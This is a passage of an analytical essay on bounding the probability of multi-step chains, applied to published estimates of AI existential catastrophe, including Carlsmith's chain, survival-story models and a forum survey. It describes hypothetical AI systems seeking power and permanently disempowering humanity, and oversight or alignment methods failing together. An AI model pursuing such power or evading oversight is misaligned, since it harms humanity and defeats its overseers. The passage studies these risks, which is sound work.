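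Ferson and colleagues point out that when an analyst knows only a range for one of two quantities, the bounds on their sum are usually the same under every assumption about dependence. This is not true of a range for the probability of an event, which is why the two steps at the start of the section had bounds of 0.30 to 0.56 assuming independence but 0.10 to 0.70 without that assumption.

M. J. Frank, Roger Nelsen and Berthold Schweizer extended Makarov's result in 1987 to any operation whose result rises with each quantity. For the product of two positive quantities, the analyst considers all x and y whose product, rather than sum, is z. Suppose a forecaster thinks a first step's probability is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.8, and thinks the same of the second step's probability given the first. The probability of the whole chain is then 0.25, 0.40 or 0.64. The formula gives a chance between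 0.5 and 1 that it is at most 0.40, compared with 0.75 if the two estimates are independent.

Williamson and Downs turned these results into practical algorithms in 1990 and applied them to p-boxes. For a sum or a product, the lower bound uses the lower curves of both inputs and the upper bound uses the upper curves. A difference or a quotient falls as the second quantity rises, so the algorithms pair the lower curve of one input with the upper curve of the other.

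### Why varying the correlation misses the bounds

Analysts who are unsure about dependence often run a simulation many times with correlations from −1 to 1 and report the range of results. In the building example, the usual simulation methods would give at most a 0.50 chance of finishing within four weeks, which is the value under perfect dependence, but the true upper bound is 0.75.

The pairing that attains 0.75 has a correlation of only 0.2. The two durations move in opposite directions when they are short, but the longest first task always comes with the longest second task. A standard simulation with the same correlation gives a chance of about 0.4, because it uses one family of joint distributions in which the dependence has the same general pattern throughout. Changing the correlation or running more simulations does not reproduce the pattern in this pairing.

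Ferson and Siegrist consider two quantities, each uniformly distributed between 1 and 25. If nothing is known about their dependence, the probability that their sum is below 10 lies between 0 and 1/3. It is between 5% and 6% under independence and 1/6 under perfect dependence. They add that calculating the bounds without assuming anything about dependence takes less computing than a simulation that assumes independence.

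Even knowing the correlation usually narrows the bounds only a little. Ferson and colleagues repeated the calculation for two quantities spread over the whole numbers from 1 to 25, with the correlation fixed at zero. The bounds kept most of their width, and those for the most extreme sums did not change. If the quantities are evenly spread, a sum of 7 or less can have probability 0.21 even when the correlation is zero, nearly ten times its probability under independence. A correlation close to 1 or −1 narrows the bounds much more, because few joint distributions have such a correlation.

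Another common shortcut, simulating the dependence that makes the result as spread out as possible, can understate the probability of an extreme outcome. For a sum of two quantities, perfect dependence produces the largest variance, but the four-week deadline shows that a different dependence can make an extreme outcome more likely.

### Bounding a whole model

Williamson and Downs's formulas handle one operation at a time. Berleant and Goodman-Strauss used linear programming for the same task in 1998, and Iskandar's paper of June 2026 extends this approach to any model that a computer can evaluate. Iskandar's method also allows some inputs to have exact distributions while others have only p-boxes.

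His method first cuts each p-box into slices of equal probability. With 20 slices, each has a probability of 0.05. Each slice covers a range of values, from the lowest that the upper curve allows to the highest that the lower curve allows. For the outbreak cost, the sixteenth slice runs from 6.7 million to 20 million, because the mean and range only loosely constrain that part of the distribution.

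Next, the method forms cells by combining one slice of each input, and finds the smallest and largest result that the model can give within each cell. These do not depend on how the inputs are related. Dependence affects only the probability that each cell receives, which the analyst can determine in one of three ways:

- Under independence, a cell's probability is the product of its slices' probabilities.
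- If the analyst specifies a copula, a function that describes how the positions of several quantities within their own distributions vary together, it determines every cell's probability.
- If the dependence is unknown, the cell probabilities become the unknowns of a linear program, constrained only by the slices' probabilities.

The program finds the lowest chance that the result is at most some threshold by putting as little probability as possible on cells whose largest result is at or below the threshold. It finds the highest chance by putting as much probability as possible on cells whose smallest result is at or below the threshold. It repeats both calculations for each threshold.

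The two building tasks are a small case with 16 cells. Six of these cells have a total of four weeks or less, and each could have a probability of up to 0.25. Treating the six cells separately gives an upper bound of 1. The linear program gives 0.75, because each task has a probability of only 0.75 of taking one, two or three weeks.

Iskandar applies the method to a decision about importing a herd of animals, adapted from a model by Troffaes and Gosling. An inspector tests ten animals. If an infected herd passes, an outbreak may follow. If a test detects disease, the importer loses the herd. The infection probability and the outbreak cost have the p-boxes described above. The test's sensitivity (how often it detects an infected animal) and specificity (how often it clears a healthy one) have exact distributions with means of 0.85 and 0.90. Iskandar compares eleven scenarios, and the table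 shows six of them.

| Assumption about dependence | Median loss, in millions | Chance that the loss exceeds 3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Independence throughout | 0.308 to 2.912 | 0 to 0.477 |
| Copula linking infection and cost | 0.308 to 2.856 | 0 to 0.464 |
| Copulas linking infection and cost, and sensitivity and specificity | 0.308 to 2.884 | 0 to 0.463 |
| Unknown between infection and cost | 0.308 to 3.024 | 0 to 0.502 |
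| Unknown within both pairs | 0.308 to 2.968 | 0 to 0.500 |
| Unknown between the two pairs | 0.308 to 3.080 | 0 to 0.525 |

In the last row, infection and cost are independent, and a copula links sensitivity and specificity. Each pair has 20 × 20 = 400 cells, so the linear program has a 400 by 400 matrix of unknown probabilities.

Iskandar finds that the dependence assumptions mainly change how bad the loss could be, but most of the width of the bounds comes from uncertainty about the inputs themselves. Even with every input independent, the chance of a loss above 3 million ranges from 0 to 0.477, and the widest scenario raises the upper end by only 0.048. A conventional simulation with one distribution per input gives a median loss of about 1.4 million and does not show that the median could be anywhere from 0.3 to 3 million. None of the scenarios leaves all the dependences unspecified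 at once, so the table does not show the full effect of knowing nothing about them.

The third decimal place is probably unreliable. The row that leaves the dependence unknown within both pairs allows every arrangement that the row above it allows, so its interval should be at least as wide. It is slightly narrower, most likely because of numerical error. Some of the extra width in the last row may also come from how Iskandar divides sensitivity and specificity into slices to link the two pairs. The lowest slice of sensitivity runs from 0 to 0.659, and the calculation allows any value in that range.

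### The costs of the method

Each added input multiplies the number of cells by its number of slices. Four inputs with 20 slices each make 160,000 cells. Iskandar evaluates the loss at the 16 corners of each cell, which takes about 2.6 million evaluations. Twenty inputs with only five slices each would make about 95 trillion cells. Checking just the corners is safe only if the model's extreme results occur there. Iskandar suggests evaluating a sample of cells or replacing a slow model with a fast approximation, but he notes that the error from sampling still needs study.

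Using fewer slices takes less computation but widens the bounds. For the two quantities spread evenly between 1 and 25, the exact upper bound on the chance of a sum of at most 10 is 0.333. Five slices per quantity give 0.40, twenty give 0.35 and a hundred give 0.34. The bounds are never too narrow, because each slice covers at least the values it should.

Slicing can also discard information where a curve jumps. In the herd example, the eleventh slice of the infection probability lies just above the median, so it should contain only values of 0.0016 or more. Iskandar's procedure gives it the whole range from 0.0002 to 0.0032 because the slice starts exactly where the upper curve jumps.

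Calculating one operation at a time avoids the growth in cells but makes the bounds less sharp. Suppose a third building task also takes one, two, three or four weeks with equal probability, and the builder wants all three finished within five weeks. Adding the third task to the p-box for the first two gives an upper bound of 0.75, which is impossible to reach. In any three-quarters of cases, each task takes at least two weeks on average, so the total averages at least six weeks and cannot be five or less in all of them. The sharp upper bound is 9/16, or about 0.56.

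The result is valid but too wide because the first addition keeps only the two curves. The upper curve for the first two tasks uses the best pairing for each deadline, and the second addition treats the curve as if one pairing could be best for every deadline. Conjunctions of steps do not have this problem, even when the steps' probabilities are ranges.

A linear program over all 64 combinations of the three tasks' durations gives the sharp value of 9/16. For twenty such tasks, the program would need about a trillion combinations. Adding the durations one at a time would take only nineteen operations but give wider bounds.

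## Bounding a published chain of steps to AI catastrophe

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates how likely AI systems are to permanently take power from humanity by 2070, giving a probability for each step in a chain leading to that catastrophe. Joseph Carlsmith was then at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The chain concerns systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would bring them.

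| Step | What happens by 2070 | Probability given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
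| 4 | Some deployed systems seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5 | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for takeovers that do not fit all six steps. The figures date from April 2021. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new figures for the steps. Small changes could explain the rise, since raising steps 3 and 5 from 40% to 56% each would bring the product to 10%. The chain is therefore a historical example, but it is useful because it is complete and explicit.

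### How Carlsmith conditioned his estimates

The 5.1% does not depend on the steps being independent. Carlsmith states each premise as conditional on all the earlier ones, so multiplying the probabilities is the chain rule. His comments suggest that he tried to condition properly. On step 4, for example, he writes that the probability of serious failures rises a lot given steps 2 and 3.

An appendix contains a more precise check. There Carlsmith drops the step about incentives and lowers the probability of step 3 from 40% to 35%, because he expects misaligned systems to look attractive to deploy less often if incentives are weak. He gives strong incentives a probability of 80%, so these figures imply a probability of 15% for step 3 when incentives are weak, since 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.35.

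The short chain ends with a 20% chance of catastrophe given steps 1 and 3, but his six original figures imply at least 22.6%. The gap is small for such rough estimates, but it shows that one person's conditional probabilities can be slightly inconsistent.

The more serious difficulty, which Carlsmith raises, is that people may struggle to imagine how their views would change if the earlier premises were true, and so may treat the premises as less correlated than they are. A probability labelled "given steps 1 to 4" may be conditional on step 4 alone, or may be an overall judgement that the estimator adjusted slightly.

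### Estimates conditional on only some of the earlier steps

The Fréchet interval still applies to such figures. Let q₁, …, qₙ be the estimates, where each qᵢ is the probability of step i given any selection of the earlier steps. The selection may include all of them, some of them or none. Then

max(0, 1 − [(1 − q₁) + … + (1 − qₙ)]) ≤ P(all steps happen) ≤ min(q₁, …, qₙ).

For the upper bound, take any step i. If the whole chain happens, so do step i and the steps in its selection. The probability that they all happen is qᵢ times the probability of the selected steps, so the chain's probability is at most qᵢ.

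The lower bound follows from a limit on the probability that the chain fails. If the chain fails, exactly one step is the first to fail. When that is step i, all the earlier steps have happened, including those in step i's selection, and step i has not. The probability that the selected steps happen and step i does not is (1 − qᵢ) times the probability of the selected steps, so it is at most 1 − qᵢ. The probability of failure is therefore at most the sum of 1 − qᵢ over all the steps, and the lower bound is 1 minus that sum.

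The result also covers figures between two such probabilities, as when a forecaster starts from the overall chance of a step and adjusts only partway towards the conditional one. The probability of the whole chain is no higher than either, so it is no higher than anything between them. The same reasoning applies to the probability that step i is the first to fail.

Knowing which earlier steps the estimator had in mind can narrow the interval. In the building project, suppose the permit has probability 0.7 and the loan has probability 0.8 given the permit. Someone estimates a 0.9 chance of hiring a builder given the permit, without thinking about the loan. Among projects with a permit, the probability of getting both the loan and the builder is then between 0.7 and 0.8. Multiplying by the permit's probability of 0.7 gives the whole project a probability between 0.49 and 0.56, compared with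 the general interval of 0.4 to 0.7.

The lower bound can be wrong if the estimates are conditional on each other in a circle. For example, if 1% of a town's projects get a permit, 1% get a loan, and 0.9% get both, then the loan has probability 0.9 given the permit, and the permit has probability 0.9 given the loan. From those two estimates, the formula would give a lower bound of 0.8 on the probability of getting both, but the true probability is 0.009.

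### What Carlsmith's figures allow

The next table applies the result to the six figures under different assumptions about what they are conditional on.

| Reading of the six figures | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Each is conditional on all the earlier steps | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| All are fully conditional except step 5, which is marginal | 0 | 12.8% |
| Conditional within steps 1–3 and within steps 4–6, but not between the groups | 0 | 20.8% |
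| All are marginal, with positive dependence | 5.1% | 40% |
| All are marginal, with unknown dependence | 0 | 40% |

In the third row, steps 1 to 3 all happen with probability 20.8%, and steps 4 to 6 with probability 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 24.7%. The probability of the whole chain is then between 0, if the two groups exclude each other, and 20.8%, if the less likely group happens only when the other does. If the groups are positively dependent, the lower bound rises to 5.1%.

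The bottom row has a lower limit of 0 because the steps' probabilities of failing add up to 2.15, which is more than 1. Steps 3 and 5 each have a probability of 40%, so they could be mutually exclusive, which alone would make the chain impossible. The upper limit is 40% because the chain can't be more likely than its least likely step.

The figures for the later steps do not make sense as marginal probabilities. If step 5 had a marginal probability of 40%, Carlsmith would have given AI a 40% chance of disempowering humanity by 2070, which is clearly not his view. Step 6 cannot have a marginal probability of 95%, because it cannot happen unless step 5 does. If the 95% is conditional on step 5 and the other five figures are marginal, the upper limit falls to 38%.

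The realistic worry is that Carlsmith conditioned on the earlier steps but did not adjust his figures enough. The chain's probability stays at or below 40% under any mixture of full and partial adjustment, provided each figure is accurate for whatever it describes. The second row shows how much one such lapse could raise the probability. Steps 1 to 4 have a joint probability of 13.5%, so if step 5 were certain given those steps, the chain's probability would be 12.8%, about two and a half times the original product.

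Some estimates made without a chain fall in the same region. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports figures of about 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and 10–20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who added that anyone who offers such a number is making a wild guess. All three are above Carlsmith's product and below 40%, so a person could accept his six figures as marginals and still hold any of these views. That person could also accept the 99.99% estimate of the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy only if most of the risk came from outside the chain. The comparison is loose because the estimates do not share a date or a definition of catastrophe.

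The 40% limit applies only to this chain, and other routes to catastrophe could add to the total risk. People who discussed Carlsmith's model for *A model based approach to AI existential risk* thought the trillion dollars of damage was an unnatural stage in some takeovers, such as a silent coup that relies on manipulation and economic pressure. The chain leaves out any such coup that could succeed without step 4. Carlsmith accepts this and therefore calls his estimates lower bounds. The essay *AI x risk integrating on the shoulders of giants* likewise lists oversimplified structure among the errors that make multiplied probabilities overconfident.

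### Ranges for each step

The figures are also uncertain. Suppose each of the first five could be ten percentage points higher or lower, and the last anywhere from 90% to 100%. The ranges are then 55–75%, 70–90%, 30–50%, 55–75%, 30–50% and 90–100%.

| Reading | Carlsmith's exact figures | With the ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Fully conditional | 5.1% | 1.7–12.7% |
| Conditional only within steps 1–3 and steps 4–6 | 0–20.8% | 0–33.8% |
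| Marginal, positive dependence | 5.1–40% | 1.7–50% |
| Marginal, unknown dependence | 0–40% | 0–50% |

With ranges of this size, doubt about the conditioning matters more than the ranges do. The ranges alone raise the upper end from 5.1% to 12.7%, while unknown dependence alone raises it to 40%. Adding the ranges to unknown dependence raises it by only ten more percentage points.

The comparison would change if the ranges were much wider. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every premise, his product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The high result is about the same as the upper limit for marginal figures, even though he changed only the figures and still treated them as fully conditional. The six figures would have to average about 86% to give 40%. Someone who finds such figures credible has as much reason to investigate the steps as the relations between them.

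The two kinds of uncertainty also call for different research. If the figures are fully conditional, better information about any step changes the answer. Learning that step 1 is certain would raise the product from 5.1% to 7.9%. If the figures are marginal and the dependence is unknown, the same discovery would leave the interval at 0–40%, because the upper limit depends only on steps 3 and 5 and the lower limit would still be zero.

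Neither table shows which values inside the ranges are likely. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates simulated the steps with uncertain probabilities and got a best estimate of 1.6%, but that kind of average depends on whether errors in the step estimates are in the same direction.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the problem from the other end. They list four ways in which humanity could survive over the next few thousand years:

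- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable systems that have such a goal.

Catastrophe happens only if all four stories fail. Each step in this chain is therefore the failure of one story, and its probability is one minus the probability that the story succeeds. Like Carlsmith, Cappelen and colleagues define each probability as conditional on the earlier stories having failed, and multiply the probabilities. They do this for five imaginary people with different views. The last column of the table gives the Fréchet interval for the case in which these people did not condition properly on the earlier failures.

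| Person | Chance that each story fails, in the order above | Product | Unknown dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.01% | 0–10% |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 6.25% | 0–50% |
| Alignment fan | 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 | 21.6% | 0–50% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 0.95, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 47.9% | 35–70% |
| Pessimist | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 65.6% | 60–90% |

The strong optimist's estimate depends most on the conditioning. Four safeguards that each fail one time in ten give a one in ten thousand chance of catastrophe only if each remains that reliable after the others have failed. If all four fail for the same reason, the chance is one in ten, a thousand times higher. The pessimist's estimate barely depends on the conditioning, because failures that are all likely must overlap a great deal, so the interval's lower limit is well above zero. The optimist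 and the pessimist therefore disagree however the failures depend on each other.

Cappelen and colleagues also consider a hesitant pessimist, who gives each story a 5–25% chance of success. They report a probability of catastrophe between about 24% and 81%. The upper figure is correct, but the lower one should be 32%, the product of four failure probabilities of 0.75. The product of five is 24%. If the dependence between the failures is unknown, the probability of catastrophe can be anywhere from 0 to 95%.

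Their main conclusion is that the risk is hard to push below 5%. Someone who gives the two plateau stories together at most an 80% chance of success leaves at least a 20% chance that extremely powerful systems will emerge. Keeping the total at 5% then requires at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight will succeed if such systems do emerge. If the 75% is an overall probability instead, the chance of catastrophe could reach 20%. Guaranteeing 5% without knowing the dependence would take 95% confidence in alignment or oversight. Doubt about whether such estimates are conditional therefore strengthens their case against confident optimism, but it weakens any claim to know the risk precisely.

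In a reply, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that this method tends to overestimate the risk, because its users may overlook ways to survive. His example is a world with many powerful, misaligned AI systems, each unable to take over because the others would stop it. Cappelen and colleagues count such a stand-off as a special case of oversight, but Dung answers that this helps only if the estimator had stand-offs in mind when choosing the probability. A catch-all for "other survival stories" has the same weakness, since nobody can estimate the probability of possibilities they have not thought of.

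Chains that end in catastrophe, such as Carlsmith's, have the opposite weakness, because they may leave out some routes to catastrophe. Dung therefore proposes treating a catastrophe chain as a lower bound and a set of survival stories as an upper bound. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong.

If Carlsmith's 5.1% is a lower bound and the moderate optimist's 6.25% is an upper bound, the probability of catastrophe would lie in a very narrow range. The strong optimist's upper bound of 0.01% would contradict Carlsmith's figure, even allowing for the different dates, because a catastrophe before 2070 is also one within the next few thousand years. Both results assume that each probability was properly conditioned on the steps or stories before it. If the figures are instead marginal and the dependence is unknown, Carlsmith's chain gives 0–40% and the strong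 optimist's stories give 0–10%, so the contradiction disappears. If the survival stories tend to fail together and the figures understate this, the product of their failure probabilities is too low and no longer serves as an upper bound. Overlooking a survival story has the opposite effect, making the product too high.

### Chains published in 2026

Recent work sets out such chains more explicitly but often leaves the probabilities open. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a sequence in which a dangerous AI-related process starts, spreads and withstands attempts to stop it, leading to a civilisation-wide catastrophe and then a failure to recover. It assigns no probabilities and notes that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole path. *We made a map of the doom debate* offers a tree of threats in which readers enter their own probabilities, test how sensitive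 the result is and compare their views with other people's. These readers face the same problem of conditioning as Carlsmith.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) models the deliberate misuse of AI. It estimates harm from the number of attacks per year, the chance that an attack gets through every stage, and the harm done by a successful attack. To get the chance of success, it multiplies the probabilities of passing each stage given that the attack has passed all the earlier ones, as in Carlsmith's chain. Where an attacker could pass a stage in any of several ways, the model combines them with an "or".

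According to the paper, AI may make the informational stages much easier without raising the overall probability much, as long as the physical stages remain very unlikely to succeed. This holds whatever the dependence between stages, because the whole chain can be no more probable than its least probable stage. But the paper adds that automated laboratories and AI tools for biological design may turn some physical barriers into informational ones. A single advance could then make several stages easier at once.

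Raising the probability of the first stage while leaving the later conditional probabilities unchanged can be misleading when AI changes who passes the first stage. Suppose that 10 of 100 would-be attackers are experts, that only they pass the first stage, and that half of them complete the rest, so five succeed. If AI then helps everyone pass the first stage, the old conditional probability of 0.5 would give 50 successes. But that probability applied only to experts. If half of the experts but only 2% of the novices can complete the later stages, the expected number of successes is 6.8, and the conditional probability falls to 0.068.

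### Whether the steps are positively dependent

If the steps are positively dependent, the product of their marginal estimates is a lower bound on the probability of the whole chain. If the estimates already account for some earlier steps, an analyst must make the slightly stronger assumption that each step is at least as likely given all the earlier steps as given only those the estimator considered.

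Some of the dependence between steps in Carlsmith's chain follows from logic. Step 6 requires step 5, step 5 requires step 4, and step 4 requires step 1. An event is always at least as likely given its preconditions as it is overall. Logic does not determine how steps 2 and 3 affect the other steps, so establishing those effects requires evidence about causes.

Carlsmith's discussion points to several causes that the steps share. Competition gives developers a reason to build these systems and to deploy them before they are safe. It also makes the damage harder to repair, because anyone who spends more to make a system safe falls behind those who do not. He writes that an adequate response to failures would probably have to address the problems that caused them, including the difficulty of alignment and the number of developers willing to take risks. These arguments support positive dependence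 between steps 2, 3, 4 and 5.

Safety methods may share weaknesses too. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven ways of aligning AI systems, including training on human feedback, having systems debate each other before a human judge, and adjusting a model's internal representations. They examine which of seven general conditions could make each method fail, such as an unwillingness to accept the cost or lost performance that safety requires, or an extreme or sudden jump in AI capabilities. They tentatively conclude that the methods share many of these weaknesses, though with notable variation.

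To show why this matters, Dung and Mai imagine ten safety methods that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is the product, one in ten billion. If the methods always fail together, it is the upper Fréchet limit, one in ten, which is a billion times higher. Stacking ten methods may not be possible, however. They note that some of the seven methods assume a different way of training AI from the one now in use, so developers could not simply add them all to the same system.

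This evidence is theoretical, since nobody has a record of advanced AI systems defeating several safety methods at once. It also mainly concerns events within steps 3 and 4 of Carlsmith's chain, where alignment methods have to fail. It supports a link to step 5 only if people would rely on the same methods to regain control.

Other work suggests similar connections. Cappelen and colleagues say that each survival story faces its own challenges, but acknowledge that those for alignment and oversight overlap, because a system in conflict with humanity would also be harder to control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both preventing a catastrophe and recovering from it, so if these break down, both can fail. Together, these arguments make a good case that the product is too low when estimators have not conditioned properly. They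 do not show by how much, so the upper limits do not change.

The response to a disaster at step 4 might make step 5 less likely. Carlsmith thinks that a serious failure might lead to recalls, regulation or international bans, and points out that nuclear accidents contributed to large cuts in the use of nuclear power. This feedback can lower the conditional probability of step 5, but never below its overall probability, because his definition of the steps makes the damage at step 4 necessary for disempowerment. If a quiet takeover could succeed without that damage, negative dependence would be possible, since a damaging public failure could make people more alert and reduce the chance of losing control altogether.

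Cappelen and colleagues describe a clearer case, in which a safety technology stops a powerful AI system from destroying a city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger system defeats the technology and destroys humanity. If the technology had failed in 2030, the accident might have led to a ban.

Failures of oversight and failures to impose a ban could then be negatively dependent, which would make the product too high. The moderate optimist gives each of the four stories a 50% chance of failing. If a ban fails in only 20% of the cases in which oversight fails, and the other relations stay the same, both fail with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 instead of 0.25, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 6.25% to 2.5%. This effect depends on oversight failing first in accidents that humanity survives, since a failure that destroys humanity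 cannot lead to a ban.

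## When errors in the estimates run together

Carlsmith stated each of his six probabilities as conditional on all the earlier steps, which accounts for dependence between the steps but not between his errors in estimating them. Someone who sets one probability too high, perhaps from general pessimism about AI, may set the others too high as well. This dependence between estimates affects the overall probability of a chain even when every figure is properly conditional.

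### Two advisers and one project

Suppose two advisers assess a building project that needs a permit and a loan. One gives the permit a probability of 0.8, and the loan a probability of 0.8 given the permit. The other gives 0.2 for both. Both advisers have conditioned correctly, so by the chain rule the project has probability 0.64 according to the optimist and 0.04 according to the pessimist. The builder thinks each adviser is equally likely to be right.

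If one adviser is right about both steps, the project's probability is the average of 0.64 and 0.04, which is 0.34. As with the election scenarios earlier, averaging each step first gives a different answer, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is correct only if being right about the permit has no bearing on being right about the loan. If the adviser who is right about the permit is always wrong about the loan, the probability is 0.16.

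The step-by-step average is wrong because the builder's own beliefs must also be conditional on the permit being granted. A granted permit raises the probability that the optimist is right from 0.5 to 0.8. The probability of the loan given the permit is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so the probability of getting both is 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34, as before. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.5 breaks the chain rule, even though each adviser's own estimates follow it.

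### The mean of a product

When the conditional probabilities are themselves uncertain, the overall probability of the chain is the mean of their product. For two steps with uncertain probabilities X and Y,

mean of XY = (mean of X) × (mean of Y) + covariance of X and Y,

where the covariance is positive if X and Y tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Suppose each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If they are independent, the mean product is 1/4. If they are always equal, it is the mean of X², which is 1/3. If they always add up to 1, it is the mean of X(1 − X), or 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

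No other relation gives a mean below 1/6 or above 1/3. Listing equally likely values for each probability, say 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for both, and pairing them off shows why. If the larger X in two pairs goes with the smaller Y, swapping the Ys raises the sum of the products by the difference between the Xs times the difference between the Ys. Repeated swaps therefore raise the mean until both lists run in the same order, and swaps the other way lower it until they run in opposite orders. In the example, the mean product is 0.31 in the same order and 0.19 in opposite orders. A continuous distribution behaves like a very long list.

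The upper limit extends to any number of steps. If some steps are higher in one case and the rest are higher in another, we can multiply the steps within each group and apply the argument for two lists to the products. That argument shows that moving all the high values into one case cannot lower the mean. For six steps that are each uniform between 0 and 1, the mean of the product is largest when all six share the same value X, which makes it the mean of X⁶, or 1/7 (14.3%). If the steps are independent, the mean is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%, about a ninth as much.

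The lower limit is harder to find, because six quantities cannot all move in opposite directions. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the mean of a sum does not depend on how its terms are related. The mean natural logarithm of a uniform probability is −1, so the mean logarithm of the product is −6 under any dependence. By Jensen's inequality, the mean of a positive quantity is at least e raised to the mean of its logarithm, so the mean product is at least e⁻⁶, or 0.248%. No arrangement reaches this bound, because the product would have to equal 0.248% every time, which is impossible whenever one step's own probability is lower than that. The true minimum is about 0.250%.

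The bounds depend on the whole distribution of each estimate. If each of the six conditional probabilities were equally likely to be 0 or 1, the estimates would behave like events. The mean of their product could then be anything from 0 to 0.5, the Fréchet interval for six events of probability 0.5. Less extreme uncertainty gives a narrower range.

### A survey of step probabilities

The best-known attempt to carry such uncertainty through a chain is the study by Bates that produced the 1.6% estimate mentioned earlier. In 2022 he asked readers of three online forums for probabilities for a version of Carlsmith's chain. His version assumed that advanced AI had already been invented, and it added a question about deliberate misuse to isolate the risk from systems outside human control. Forty-two people answered, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert.

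| Step, given the earlier ones | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use such systems | 97.2% |
| Safe systems are at first much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AI receives inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% |
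| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| Product | 18.7% |

The respondents' direct estimates of the whole risk averaged 23.2%, not far from the product.

Bates then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied in 2018 to the question of why humanity sees no alien civilisations. For each step, he picked one respondent's answer at random, then multiplied the six answers to get the risk for one simulated chain. He repeated this 5,000 times. About half the chains had a risk below 3%, while roughly 5% had a risk of 50% or more. He concluded that the actual risk is more likely than not to be below 3%, and he gave 1.6% as the best single estimate.

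His explanation is that high and low draws do not cancel. One answer of 10% among several of 60% pulls the product far down, and an answer of 100% cannot pull it back up. This is true of a typical chain. With six independent uniform probabilities, the product falls below its mean about 76% of the time. But the rare high products offset this exactly. The mean of the product still equals the product of the means, so uncertainty that is independent from step to step does not lower the overall probability.

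The 1.6% comes from the way Bates averaged. The averages in the table are geometric means of odds. He converted each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), averaged the logarithms, and converted back. Answers close to 100% pull such an average up. When he used ordinary averages instead, at a commenter's request, the product fell from 18.7% to 9.74%. The ordinary mean of the 5,000 simulated chains was 9.65%, close to that product, as it should be. The remaining fall, from 9.65% to 1.6%, came from taking a geometric mean of odds across the chains.

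### Whether the answers were correlated

Picking each answer separately assumes that a respondent's answer to one question is unrelated to their answers to the others. A commenter illustrated the problem with two imaginary forecasters, Aida and Bjorn. Aida gives each of six steps a 10% probability, and Bjorn gives each 99%. Aida's overall risk is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%. If they are equally credible and one of them is right throughout, the risk is 47%. Drawing each step at random from the pair gives a mean of about 2.6%, because nearly every simulated chain mixes the two and so includes some of Aida's low figures. People who differ that much on every step probably see the world differently. If events showed that Bjorn was wrong about the first step, a sensible reader would also trust him less on the other five.

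Bates called this the biggest limitation of his essay and tested for it by correlating the answers to each pair of questions. He found more correlations than chance would produce, and more positive than negative ones, which he took as some evidence of a general factor of optimism. Most of the correlations involved the question about how hard it is to build safe systems. He still thought independence was a reasonable assumption, because the pattern in his results held when he merged some of the steps.

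The test is too weak to support that. With 42 respondents, a correlation must be about 0.3 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and much smaller correlations matter when six factors are multiplied. Suppose six uniform estimates are all equal in one case out of ten and independent otherwise. Any two have a correlation of only 0.1, but the mean product is 0.1 × 1/7 + 0.9 × 1/64, or 2.8%, compared with 1.6% under independence.

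The low answers also cluster by person. Bates reported that five respondents gave exactly one probability below 10%, two gave two such answers, two gave three, and one gave four. That makes 19 low answers among 42 people. If these were spread at random, we would expect fewer than one respondent to give three or more, but three did.

At another commenter's suggestion, Bates made a more direct check by multiplying each respondent's own six answers and averaging the results. The mean was 17.3%, compared with 9.65% for the mixed chains, and the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to 2.3%. Missing answers account for some of the difference, but Bates accepted that ignoring correlation might be lowering his result by about half. He did not think this invalidated his estimate, since his uncertainty covered more than a factor of ten. For the mean, however, assuming independence had removed almost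 half of the risk implied by the respondents' own answers.

### Which average to use

Ross Rheingans-Yoo objected to the geometric mean itself. In his example, a fair coin decides whether a second coin will land heads 99% or 1% of the time. The chance that the second coin lands heads is 50%, but the geometric mean of the two probabilities is 9.9%. The geometric mean for tails is also 9.9%, so the two do not add up to 100%.

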